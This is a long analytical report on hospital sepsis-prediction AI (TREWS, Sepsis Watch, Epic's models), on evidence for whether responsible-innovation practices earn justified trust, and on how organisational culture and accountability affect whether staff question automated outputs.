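A 2022 mortality study by Adams and colleagues covered more than 590,000 encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), and 6,877 patients who met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

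All these patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the study compares fast responses with slow or missing ones and does not show what would have happened without the system. Response times were not randomly assigned. A short-staffed ward might be slow both to answer alerts and to give antibiotics, and more of its patients would die even if the alerts made no difference. Clinicians may also have taken longer to respond to alerts for patients whose other illnesses made sepsis harder to recognise, and those illnesses could have raised the death rate. The adjustment can remove such differences only as far as the records captured them.

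Henry and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop TREWS, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed hospital that used it. None fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked vital signs against fixed limits, but they still used it. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, reading about its validation and hearing a colleague or department head recommend it. They also valued being able to question the developers and ask for changes.

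One of those changes, made at the clinicians' request, delayed each alert until the system detected a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a doctor could verify the alert at the bedside. The hospital accepted less early warning in return.

### Separating the model from the hospital

Sepsis Watch and TREWS had close support from clinicians, and the first Epic model often did not. Preparation may explain why their results differed, but this contrast does not prove it.

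| | Sepsis Watch | First Epic model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The hospital's own staff | Records vendor | University researchers |
| First recipient of alerts | Rapid response nurse | Patient's medical team | Doctors and nurses treating the patient |
| Correct alerts | 20% of high-risk warnings | 12% | 38% of those evaluated |
| Sepsis cases caught | No comparable figure | 33% | 82% |
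| Evidence on deaths | Anecdotal | Disputed | Fewer after prompt confirmation |

These figures are hard to compare because the hospitals treated different patients and the researchers asked different questions. At Michigan, researchers applied one definition of sepsis to every stay, while the 38% for TREWS depends on clinicians' judgements. TREWS also flagged patients only after organ dysfunction, and alerts are more likely to be correct when a patient is already deteriorating.

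Above all, the models differed in quality. If a model misses two-thirds of cases, nurses who ignore it may be well prepared and right to distrust it. Even perfect training and ample staff could not have made the first Epic model detect the 1,709 cases it missed at Michigan. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* accepts that no single cause explains the gap between Epic and TREWS, but considers clinicians' involvement in design a major factor. The comparison is too confounded to show how much their involvement mattered.

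Adjusting statistically for accuracy would not solve this problem, because preparation can itself improve a model. Duke's clinicians chose the data and the threshold, and the clinicians who used TREWS changed the timing of its alerts. Comparing only equally accurate systems would leave out these benefits of preparation, while ignoring accuracy would credit preparation with differences that came from better algorithms or easier patients. Researchers need to change the model while keeping the hospital the same, and then do the reverse.

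### Two models in the same hospitals

Epic released a replacement for its first model in 2022, which allows the first of these comparisons. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background, and the clinical workflow did not otherwise change.

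The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Better staff preparation cannot explain this improvement, because both models ran in the same hospitals. But it may be partly because each health system had first tuned the new model on data from its own past patients.

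The test may slightly favour the new model. Patients counted as having sepsis only if they received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order these could turn a flagged patient into a confirmed case. The old model ran silently, so its scores could not have this effect. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

The four systems also show how much local conditions matter when hospitals buy the same product. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable until that result arrives. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.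 A hospital with a slow laboratory therefore benefits less from the model, even if its staff are keen to use it.

Even the new model produces many false alarms. A nurse responding to an alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon, but the hospitals would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 still used the original, four years after the Michigan results.

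There is less evidence from the opposite comparison, with one model in several organisations. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Such a test can show whether the scores are accurate elsewhere, but not whether another hospital's nurses would read the records and make the calls.

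*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened to patients. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where about 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with 60% under usual care. Because the trial used random assignment, its alerts are much more likely to have caused the difference than those in the TREWS study. But the trial tested the alerts together with one hospital's way of responding to them, so a less prepared hospital might not get the same benefit.

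Another hospital system, like Duke, sent alerts to nurses first. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports that nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to physicians, and that the patients in those cases were more likely to receive timely antibiotics. Passing on the alerts may have led to the quicker treatment. But nurses presumably passed on the most convincing cases, and physicians would probably have treated many of those patients quickly anyway.

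### What clinicians hear about flagged patients

Some observations from these hospitals help explain trust, but they cannot show which programme was best. At Duke, clinicians with no formal role in information technology recommended Sepsis Watch to their peers as a home-grown solution. Some had worked on the system for two years, so they had grounds for their praise. The team called the system a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. This may have avoided some initial suspicion, but it did not help staff judge the warnings.

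The nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did. This may be because the nurses had received data on the programme's success, whereas several physicians said they had not heard how it was doing and wanted to know. It may also be because three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven physicians, or because the nurses enjoyed their new role while the physicians had to put up with the interruptions. Fifteen interviews are too few to separate these explanations.

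The physicians' low trust in the system may have been justified, since four in five high-risk warnings were false and the physicians said they already thought about sepsis constantly. The nurses, who were comparing Sepsis Watch with older and worse alerts, may also have been right. A system can be a great improvement on its predecessor and still give an experienced emergency doctor little new information.

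The kind of feedback also matters. Elish (2018) studied Sepsis Watch during its development through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. Sendak and colleagues report that statistics mattered most to hospital leaders, while front-line clinicians cared more about individual patients. Several physicians therefore asked to hear about cases they had missed but Sepsis Watch had caught.

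Such success stories would probably increase trust in almost any system, even an inaccurate one. The first Epic model correctly flagged 843 stays with sepsis in ten months at Michigan, so the hospital could have told its doctors nearly three success stories a day, even though the model missed twice as many cases as it caught. To calibrate their trust, doctors also need to hear about the false alarms, the patients the system missed and whether someone had suspected sepsis before the alert. Duke presented both failures and successes at staff meetings.

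Clinicians who used TREWS said they might be persuaded to act before symptoms appeared if they dismissed an alert and later learned that the patient had sepsis. Rather than wait for each doctor to have that experience, a hospital could follow up every dismissed alert and send the results to the whole department, including the many cases where the doctor was right to dismiss it.

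## Responsible innovation and whether it earns trust

People who study new technologies would use the term "responsible innovation" for much of Duke's preparation for Sepsis Watch, such as the silent trial and the talks about when to switch the software off. Supporters of responsible innovation think it leads to better technology, and many also expect it to earn people's trust. The expectation about trust needs separate evidence, because nurses could distrust a system that their hospital prepared with great care, or trust a poor one after reading a well-designed leaflet.

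### A balloon that never flew

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) give the best-known account of responsible innovation in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. Their framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They developed these partly through SPICE, a British geoengineering project that studied whether particles released high in the atmosphere could counter global warming by reflecting sunlight. As an early step, engineers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon tethered one kilometre above a disused airfield.

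The trial involved spraying a little water over an airfield, which would have endangered almost nobody, but the public bodies funding the project still required it to pass a stage gate, a review at which they could let it proceed, delay it or stop it. An independent panel judged the plans against five criteria. It was satisfied that the team had managed the risks and complied with regulations, but it wanted more work on explaining the project's purpose, considering future uses and their effects, and finding out what the public and interested groups thought. The funders postponed the trial in 2011. The researchers cancelled it the following year, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and concerns about a related patent application.

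An ordinary safety review would probably have approved the trial, because the water was harmless. The panel also asked what the trial might lead to, and its advice mattered because the funders could act on it. The case is weaker evidence about trust, because someone who opposed geoengineering might have come to trust the reviewers more without trusting the technology any more.

### The same practice on a hospital ward

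For a team building the ward's alert software, each dimension could take up part of an ordinary working day:

- Anticipation is asking what might follow from a technology, including what might follow if it works. The team asks what the hospital would do if the alerts proved reliable, and realises that managers might cut the number of nurses at night.
- Reflexivity is examining one's own assumptions and accepting that others may see the problem differently. An engineer notices that the model counts patients as having had sepsis only if someone entered a billing code for it, and asks a doctor to compare the codes with 50 patients' records.
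- Inclusion is bringing in the people whom the technology will affect. Two night nurses and a former patient try out a mock-up while the team is still deciding who should receive the alerts.
- Responsiveness is changing course because of what the team has learned. The nurses point out that many alerts would arrive during the shift change, and the team leader postpones the launch to fix this.

Responsiveness is the easiest of the four to leave out, because a team can hold workshops and write lists of risks without changing anything. It is also the only one of the four that makes the team miss a deadline.

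The framework leaves a lot to judgement. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues call the dimensions anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive in a companion chapter, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*. They admit that the term "responsible innovation" lacks clarity in both concept and practice. They want people to question a technology's purposes as well as its products. A team that only asks how to make the alerts more accurate would not consider whether the ward needs more nurses instead.

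### From good practice to justified trust

The argument that responsible innovation earns trust has three premises:

1. Responsible innovation makes AI systems more trustworthy.
2. Users can tell whether a developer has practised it.
3. What users learn moves their trust towards the level the system deserves.

The argument that responsible innovation earns trust fails if any of its assumptions is false. If careful development made no difference to quality, telling users about it would mislead them. If users could not tell careful developers from careless ones, they would trust both equally.

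Under the third premise, trust can fall. A team that examines its software honestly may find that the software performs badly on surgical patients, and a nurse who hears this should trust its alerts for those patients less. The argument therefore does not show that responsible innovation will make reluctant staff accept a system, which is what some managers want from it.

### Who can delay a launch

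Responsible innovation can improve a system only if someone can act on its findings. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to ethics staff, but ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade product managers to find the time and money. One interviewee very rarely used words such as "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

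Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious suggestion threatened the launch date. Engineers who were offered tools for measuring fairness wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Companies reorganised their teams so often that one intern had three bosses in three months, which makes it hard to rely on personal persuasion. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the 25 who took part may not be typical.

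For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people who work in product management. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, who uphold standards set by senior leaders, rather than as gatekeepers, who decide what to release. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. Because ethics staff looked to product managers, who looked to their leaders or to other teams, a flawed system can reach customers without anyone having decided that its flaws were acceptable.

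Smith and colleagues' survey suggests that people mostly take steps that don't require permission. About 47% of respondents had taken steps to protect data privacy, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had tested one by attacking it. The researchers say that delaying a product requires the organisation's backing.

Smith and colleagues also report that some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions. This overstates their result, which is an odds ratio of 14.44 for the link between having a policy on generative AI and testing a system by attacking it. If 3% of people without such a policy did this testing, that ratio would mean about 31% of people with one did, or ten times as many. Respondents reported both the policy and the testing themselves, and a company that cares about safety may well introduce both, so the survey cannot show how much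 testing a new policy would produce.

Conditions have improved in some respects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The more recent studies describe specialised jobs, routine fairness tests and documentation that counts towards people's performance targets. Yet nearly all the studies mention that organisations support responsible AI work less than they support building and releasing products.

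People can also do this work badly. Some practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. After such work, a team may be more confident in a system that is no better.

The 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed are much more informative about how people do this work than about whether it produces better systems. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues left out research that tested tools without involving practitioners, so better evidence on particular tools may exist elsewhere.

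Some failures have causes other than commercial pressure. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. Most were strongly committed to that purpose, but they disagreed about what acting responsibly required. For instance, developers treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements by people who do sex work by choice. An investigator may worry most about missing a victim, while a support organisation may worry most about exposing someone to the police by mistake. Giving an ethics officer the power to stop a system's launch would not settle which of them was right.

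A defender of responsible innovation could reply that companies whose ethics staff cannot change anything are not practising it, because they lack responsiveness. This is a fair reading of the four dimensions, and it makes the first premise much more plausible, since a team that can fix the faults it finds will usually build a better system than one that can't. But it also makes the second premise harder to defend, because users would have to find out whether anyone could have stopped the launch, which they cannot learn from a company's list of principles.

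### What outsiders can see

Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that 95% of the careful ones publish ethical principles, compared with 85% of the careless ones. A hospital that sees a developer's principles should then estimate a 53% chance that the developer is careful, up from 50%. A badge that any company can award itself is equally weak evidence of care. The survey by Smith and colleagues is consistent with this, since the more common practices, such as attending a course, were mostly ones that cause no delay.

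Formal requirements can also have little effect in practice. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination apply, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or experts to do it. If a hospital asked such a supplier whether it required fairness testing, the supplier could truthfully say yes, but that answer would mislead the hospital about the supplier's ability to do the testing.

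Developers distinguish between building a good system and showing others that it is good. *Transformations and Revelations* (Bruijne, Mols and Pridmore, 2025), a study led from the Dutch research organisation TNO, followed an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI. In 2021 and 2022, the study's researchers, who were also partners in the project, observed meetings, read project documents and interviewed 22 people, mainly developers and researchers.

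The building work, which they call transformation, included turning ideas such as privacy and transparency into 81 requirements, collecting representative data and fitting new systems into old ones. Something could get lost at each step. Partners in the project first had to agree on what "transparency" and "resilience" meant, because each used the words differently. One adviser complained that following the European Commission's guidance had come to feel like filling in forms.

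Revelation means making trustworthiness visible to others. Developers documented how they had built a model, explained its outputs, presented their code at conferences and pointed to the reputation of their partners and funders. One senior researcher said that EU funding added a layer of trust because projects have to compete for it. Winning funding is some evidence about the people and the plan, but funders choose a project before the system exists, so their choice cannot show that the finished system works.

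Developers can reveal a lot after transforming very little. They also choose what to reveal, sometimes for good reasons, since publishing every detail of a security system would help attackers. An explanation produced after the fact may not match how the model reached its answer. Bruijne and colleagues recognise that people may trust a system too much if nobody examines what developers reveal. They explain how developers create conditions for trust before deployment, but they did not measure whether any user's trust changed.

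### When trust does not follow

Users may decline to trust a system even when they know it is good, and they may be right to. Bruijne and colleagues mention Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to pursue welfare recipients for supposed debts. It caused hardship and depression and contributed to suicides. Someone who went through this would reasonably want far more evidence than other people before trusting another system from the same agency, however carefully the agency had developed it.

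People sometimes object to how an AI system will be used, even if it is accurate. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note long-standing criticism that anti-trafficking work has served to justify surveillance and immigration enforcement, sometimes harming migrants and sex workers. A migrant may accept that a system finds exploited people reliably and still fear what the authorities will do after finding them. Publishing the error rates would not address this fear, because the migrant distrusts the institution and could be entirely right to do so.

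Evidence that an AI system was developed carefully may also not persuade some users to trust it. Responsible AI UK, which coordinates academic research on responsible AI in Britain, suggests in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that people may judge other people by both intentions and effects but machines by effects alone. If so, learning how careful the developers were could improve a nurse's opinion of them without changing the nurse's opinion of the system's alerts.

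Trust can also rise too far. Doctors like those in Singapore, who merely assume that somebody has validated their software, would be just as reassured if nobody had. A description of good practice also applies to a system as a whole, so a nurse who hears that the developers consulted patients for a year may trust every alert a little more, including the alerts on surgical patients that are usually wrong.

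### Checks that a project can fail

An independent check is the most direct answer to the problem of badges that are easy for careless developers to obtain. If 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones would pass the check, a developer that passes has an 82% probability of being careful, compared with 53% for one that only publishes principles. The improvement comes entirely from the careless developers who fail, so a check that nobody fails is no more useful than a badge.

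Someone must also fix the faults an auditor finds. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not carried out. The balloon trial's reviewers avoided this problem because the funders could postpone the trial. A hospital has similar power over a supplier if it makes payment depend on the results of a local test. However, audits cost money, and RAi UK warns that smaller companies may lack the expertise and resources for them. A small developer may therefore be careful but have no certificate because it cannot afford an audit.

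Publishing a system's limits helps users calibrate their trust, which praise for the developers cannot do. For example, the ward's software might send 100 alerts, 60 about patients with pneumonia and 40 about patients who have just had surgery, and be right in 24 of the 60 and 2 of the 40. A nurse who knows only that 26% of alerts are correct has no reason to see one patient before another. If the supplier publishes the separate rates, 40% for pneumonia and 5% for surgery, the nurse knows to start with the pneumonia patients, who include 24 of the 26 patients actually deteriorating.

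Suppliers are also more convincing when they publish a weakness than when they publish a principle, because admitting a weakness may lose them a sale. For software with a narrow purpose, engineers can state the conditions under which they have shown it to work, called its operational design domain. RAi UK points out that this is much harder for general-purpose systems such as large language models, because people use them for tasks that nobody tested. A list of such a model's known failures will always be incomplete, and users could mistake it for complete.

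Involving users comes closest to the original idea of responsible innovation, but it often happens too late. Deng and colleagues found that companies mostly bring users in after settling a product's main features, and often indirectly, through staff who study users. By then a nurse, for example, can report that an alert is confusing, but it is too late to suggest sending it to someone else. The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when teams consulted them early, while a product's direction was still open.

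Involving users in design has a drawback that its advocates seldom mention. Clinicians requested a change to the TREWS sepsis alerts that made the alerts easier to verify but also delayed them. Whether that made the system more trustworthy depends on how much one values early warning. People who help design a system may also trust it because it is partly theirs. A hospital that surveyed only the nurses who attended the design workshops would probably overestimate how much the rest of the ward trusts the system.

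### What British programmes have done and measured

The UK has put public money into these ideas through the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme and, more recently, Responsible Ai UK. DAISY, a project in the earlier programme, brought together two universities and a hospital trust to build a prototype robot that helps assess patients in an emergency department. The aim was to shorten waiting times and reduce doctors' workload.

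RAi UK's 2025 paper draws lessons from that programme, similar European work and an April 2025 workshop. It concludes that developing a system together with experts in the field makes it more trustworthy and usable. It says the programme's projects and work in healthcare demonstrate this, but gives no figures. It also calls for more evaluation of how such collaboration affects trustworthiness and better evidence on how to include groups that are usually left out, and describes real collaboration as the exception. Its favourable conclusion is best read as the considered opinion of people with experience of these projects.

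Trust is hard to measure. RAi UK notes that organisations often measure something related instead, such as how much people use a system or how often they complain. These measures can mislead, because usage reflects reliance rather than trust, and nurses who have given up on the alert software may stop complaining.

The IDEAL framework from surgery, which RAi UK recommends, seems more promising. A surgical robot goes through laboratory work, then early patient trials that its developers learn from, and then larger randomised trials with close monitoring. Like the balloon trial's stage gate, this gives reviewers several chances to stop a project. It also produces evidence about patients, which a review of plans and documents cannot.

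The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has built its AI governance around senior officials. It published five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and a more detailed policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), in 2024. In response, 17 defence organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers oversee training, make sure staff have a way to raise serious risks, and submit a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence.

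The officers do not develop, test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for showing that any particular system is safe. Local teams manage most risks, but very senior officials or ministers may have to approve systems that are novel, contentious or high-risk. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the officers' first statements, describes the work as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but every statement listed a shortage of suitably qualified staff as the biggest difficulty. Without experts, an officer can confirm that a team has completed a risk assessment but not that the assessment is any good.

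The MOD expects this work to strengthen public trust, and says that JSP 936 has already given its project teams more confidence. The summary contains no measure of trust among the public or the people who use the systems, and interviews with military users are a better guide to users' trust. It also gives no example of a project that the process delayed, changed or stopped, though there may be cases that the MOD cannot publish. Without such examples, an outsider cannot tell whether the review is lenient or the projects had few problems.

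None of these studies or programmes compares users' trust in systems developed with and without responsible innovation. The MOD could start by asking staff in its 17 organisations the same questions each year, since some have dedicated teams for responsible AI and others have barely begun. But those organisations use very different systems, so differences in trust would be hard to interpret.

An experiment could test the three premises separately. Researchers would take two versions of the same software, the original and one that its developers had revised after working with nurses and outside reviewers. Testing both on past cases would show whether the revisions had improved the software. The researchers would then give each version to two different groups of nurses in a simulation, and truthfully tell one of the two groups how the developers had built it. If the account of the process helps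 nurses calibrate their trust, it should raise trust in the better version and lower it in the worse one. If it raises trust in both, it is making nurses trust the software more regardless of how well it performs.

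## Organisational culture and the willingness to question an AI system

Nurses who know that the ward's alert software does badly on surgical patients can protect their own patients, but the hospital can fix the software only if they also tell someone. Whether they do depends partly on organisational culture, the shared assumptions and habits that determine what its members treat as normal, rewarded or risky. Safety culture is the part that concerns danger, such as whether staff stop work over a small irregularity. Psychological safety is narrower still, the shared belief that people in a team can ask questions, express doubt or admit error without punishment, and it can differ between two wards of the same hospital.

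Organisational culture differs from written policy. A hospital may have a policy that any nurse can challenge an alert, but nurses learn the culture from what happened to the last colleague who tried it. Culture also differs from readiness, which concerns a particular change. A ward may be fully committed to its new alerts and have enough staff to handle them, but that commitment could make the one nurse who doubts them look disloyal.

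### What happens to a doubt

The software might give a low risk score to a patient who had an operation yesterday, while the night nurse thinks the patient looks worse. The software can be fixed only if the nurse notices the conflict and reports it, someone with authority takes the report seriously, and the hospital acts on it.

People can miss an automated system's errors even when they know it makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flying tasks. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond to events. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that their gauges and map were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, these students missed 2.4 of them on average, compared with 0.2 for the students who had no aid. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, they followed 3.9 on average. Students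 with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

An organisation affects whether staff notice an AI system's errors by how much time and effort it allows for checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinising it. A hospital that praises nurses for clearing alerts quickly discourages them from looking closely.

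A nurse who doubts an AI system's output takes a risk by speaking up, because a tired doctor may come for nothing. The classic evidence on speaking up is Amy Edmondson's 1999 field study of 51 manufacturing teams. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) reports that teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, which includes asking for help and discussing mistakes. This was an association, and the effect could run the other way, since a team that discusses its mistakes without bad consequences may come to feel safe. The teams were also not judging AI outputs, but the finding probably applies there too, because a nurse who questions software that is usually right, and that management chose, has at least as much to fear as someone who questions a colleague.

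A low number of error reports is also easy to misread. A ward that reports two errors a month may have excellent software, or its nurses may be afraid to report problems. A manager who counts every report against the ward will discourage reporting without reducing errors.

Even a clear warning can fail to influence a decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, discusses Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching in temperatures below the rockets' design range raised the risk of failure. Because of pressures at NASA and its contractor, those warnings did not stop the launch. Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a fault as normal because it has not yet done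 visible harm.

Ward staff might be alarmed the first time the software gives a low score to a deteriorating surgical patient. By the twentieth time, they would tell a new nurse that it always does that. Twenty occurrences without serious harm should reassure them less than they do. If staff began by thinking it equally likely that the fault was harmless and that it seriously harmed one in 50 affected patients, they should now be only 60% confident that it is harmless. Even the dangerous fault would cause no serious harm in 20 occurrences 67% of the time.

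High-reliability organisations keep strong safety records even though some of their equipment is unreliable. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations treat anomalies and near misses as information about the state of the system. They investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame, and they spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who decides. A ward could copy them by recording every conflict between a nurse's judgement and the software's score, whether or not the patient was harmed, and naming a doctor to review the list each week.

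An organisation can listen to a concern and still respond to it badly. Kroll and colleagues recount that risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates would threaten the bank's bond holdings. In response, they changed core assumptions in the risk model, but the bank still held too much risk. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money, which led to its collapse. A hospital would make the same mistake if it responded to complaints about missed patients by changing what counts as a miss.

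Weakness at any of these steps limits the effect of the others. Suppose staff notice 40 of every 100 wrong outputs and report half of those, managers investigate half of the reports, and the hospital acts on half of the investigations. The hospital then acts on only 5 of the 100 wrong outputs. If staff felt safe enough to report everything they noticed, that number would double to 10, but the hospital would still not act on the other 90.

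A recurring fault gives the hospital more chances to act. If each occurrence had an independent 5% chance of prompting action, the hospital would have a 64% chance of acting at least once in 20 occurrences. The chances are not independent if the same manager dismisses every report. Normalisation also makes action less likely, because each time the fault passes without harm, the next nurse is less likely to mention it.

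### Using AI and questioning it

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees at one global consulting firm about psychological safety and AI use. Employees rated 11 statements, such as "It is easy to ask a member of this team for help." As the researchers expected, those who felt safer were more likely to use AI at work. The results did not support their other two expectations, that AI users who felt safer would use it more often and would have used it for longer.

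| Outcome | Employees analysed | Difference for each extra point of psychological safety | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at work | 2,228 | Odds 30% higher | 13% to 49% higher |
| Frequency of use, on a six-point scale | 1,232 | 0.08 points higher | 0.02 lower to 0.18 higher |
| Length of use, on a six-point scale | 1,233 | 0.01 points higher | 0.10 lower to 0.12 higher |

The link between psychological safety and AI adoption was modest and did not differ significantly by seniority, experience or region. About 56% of the employees used AI. By a rough calculation from the published figures, an employee whose psychological safety was one standard deviation above average would have had about a 60% chance of using it. Reich and colleagues describe psychological safety as a meaningful but secondary influence, although their paper's subtitle calls it "the Key to AI Transformation".

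The result for length of use also does not fit well with their explanation. If feeling safe made people quicker to try AI, those who felt safer should have been using it for longer, but they had not. Because everyone answered the survey only once, it cannot show whether feeling safe led people to adopt AI. The analysis also used each person's feeling of safety, so it offers little evidence about beliefs that whole teams share.

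The main limitation is that the survey measured whether people used AI tools in their workflow, not whether they questioned them. A consultant who pastes AI answers into a report unread and one who checks every figure both count as users. A consultant who tried the tool, found serious errors and gave it up counts as a non-user, despite having questioned it more than most. The survey therefore provides no evidence that psychological safety leads people to challenge AI. If psychological safety mainly helps hesitant people start using AI, it could even mean that more wrong answers reach users who cannot yet catch them.

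### Leaders who say they welcome dissent

The questionnaire in *Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, September 2026) comes closer to measuring whether people can question AI. It divides leadership in AI-enabled work into 36 kinds of behaviour, with three statements for each. One of them, open AI voice and dissent, covers making it safe for team members to question AI output. Another, context-sensitive reliance calibration, covers deciding how far to rely on AI in each situation. Akben and Coyne developed the questionnaire using 590 responses from people who led at least one person or team, then tested it on 601 other leaders.

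The dissent scale was acceptably consistent (reliability of 0.76), but the survey form that contained it did not fit the proposed structure well. Its comparative fit index was 0.89, just under the lower of the two usual standards, 0.90 and 0.95, and the model estimated 238 quantities from only 202 people. The dissent and reliance scales were on separate forms completed by different leaders, so the study cannot show whether leaders who welcome doubts about AI also rely on it more sensibly.

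A bigger limitation is that leaders rated themselves, with an average score of 5.75 out of 7 for open dissent. A leader who humiliates doubters will soon stop hearing doubts, and may sincerely conclude that the team has none. Team members could have corrected this impression, but the researchers did not survey them.

The same leaders rated themselves 4.20 for running regular AI experiments and learning routines. They agreed more strongly that they welcomed doubts than that they held sessions where doubts might come up. The gap may partly reflect the wording of the statements, which the researchers have not published.

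Leaders with higher scores on this form also reported better AI security and risk management. The scores explained a further 24% of the variation in those reports after accounting for established measures such as team psychological safety. But the same leaders provided both the scores and the reports in one survey, so anyone with a generous view of their own leadership would tend to score high on both. To find out whether a head nurse welcomes dissent, a hospital could ask the other nurses and count how many of their doubts about alerts led to an investigation.

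### Making people answer for their decisions

Organisations can also try to make people question AI by holding them accountable, so that people expect to justify their performance to someone. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias than the other participants.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated airline-style flights with automation that sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and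 colleagues, 1996) reports a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots, some of whom may also have taken part in the *Automation Bias* experiment.

Accountability seemed to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. However, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was their responsibility did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did.

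One explanation is that accountability matters most to people who otherwise have little at stake. A pilot already answers for the lives of passengers, so a researcher's instruction adds little, while a student in a laboratory may have had no other reason to check. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is consistent with this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not, and all four of those had experts doing tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that participants in many of the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of skill.

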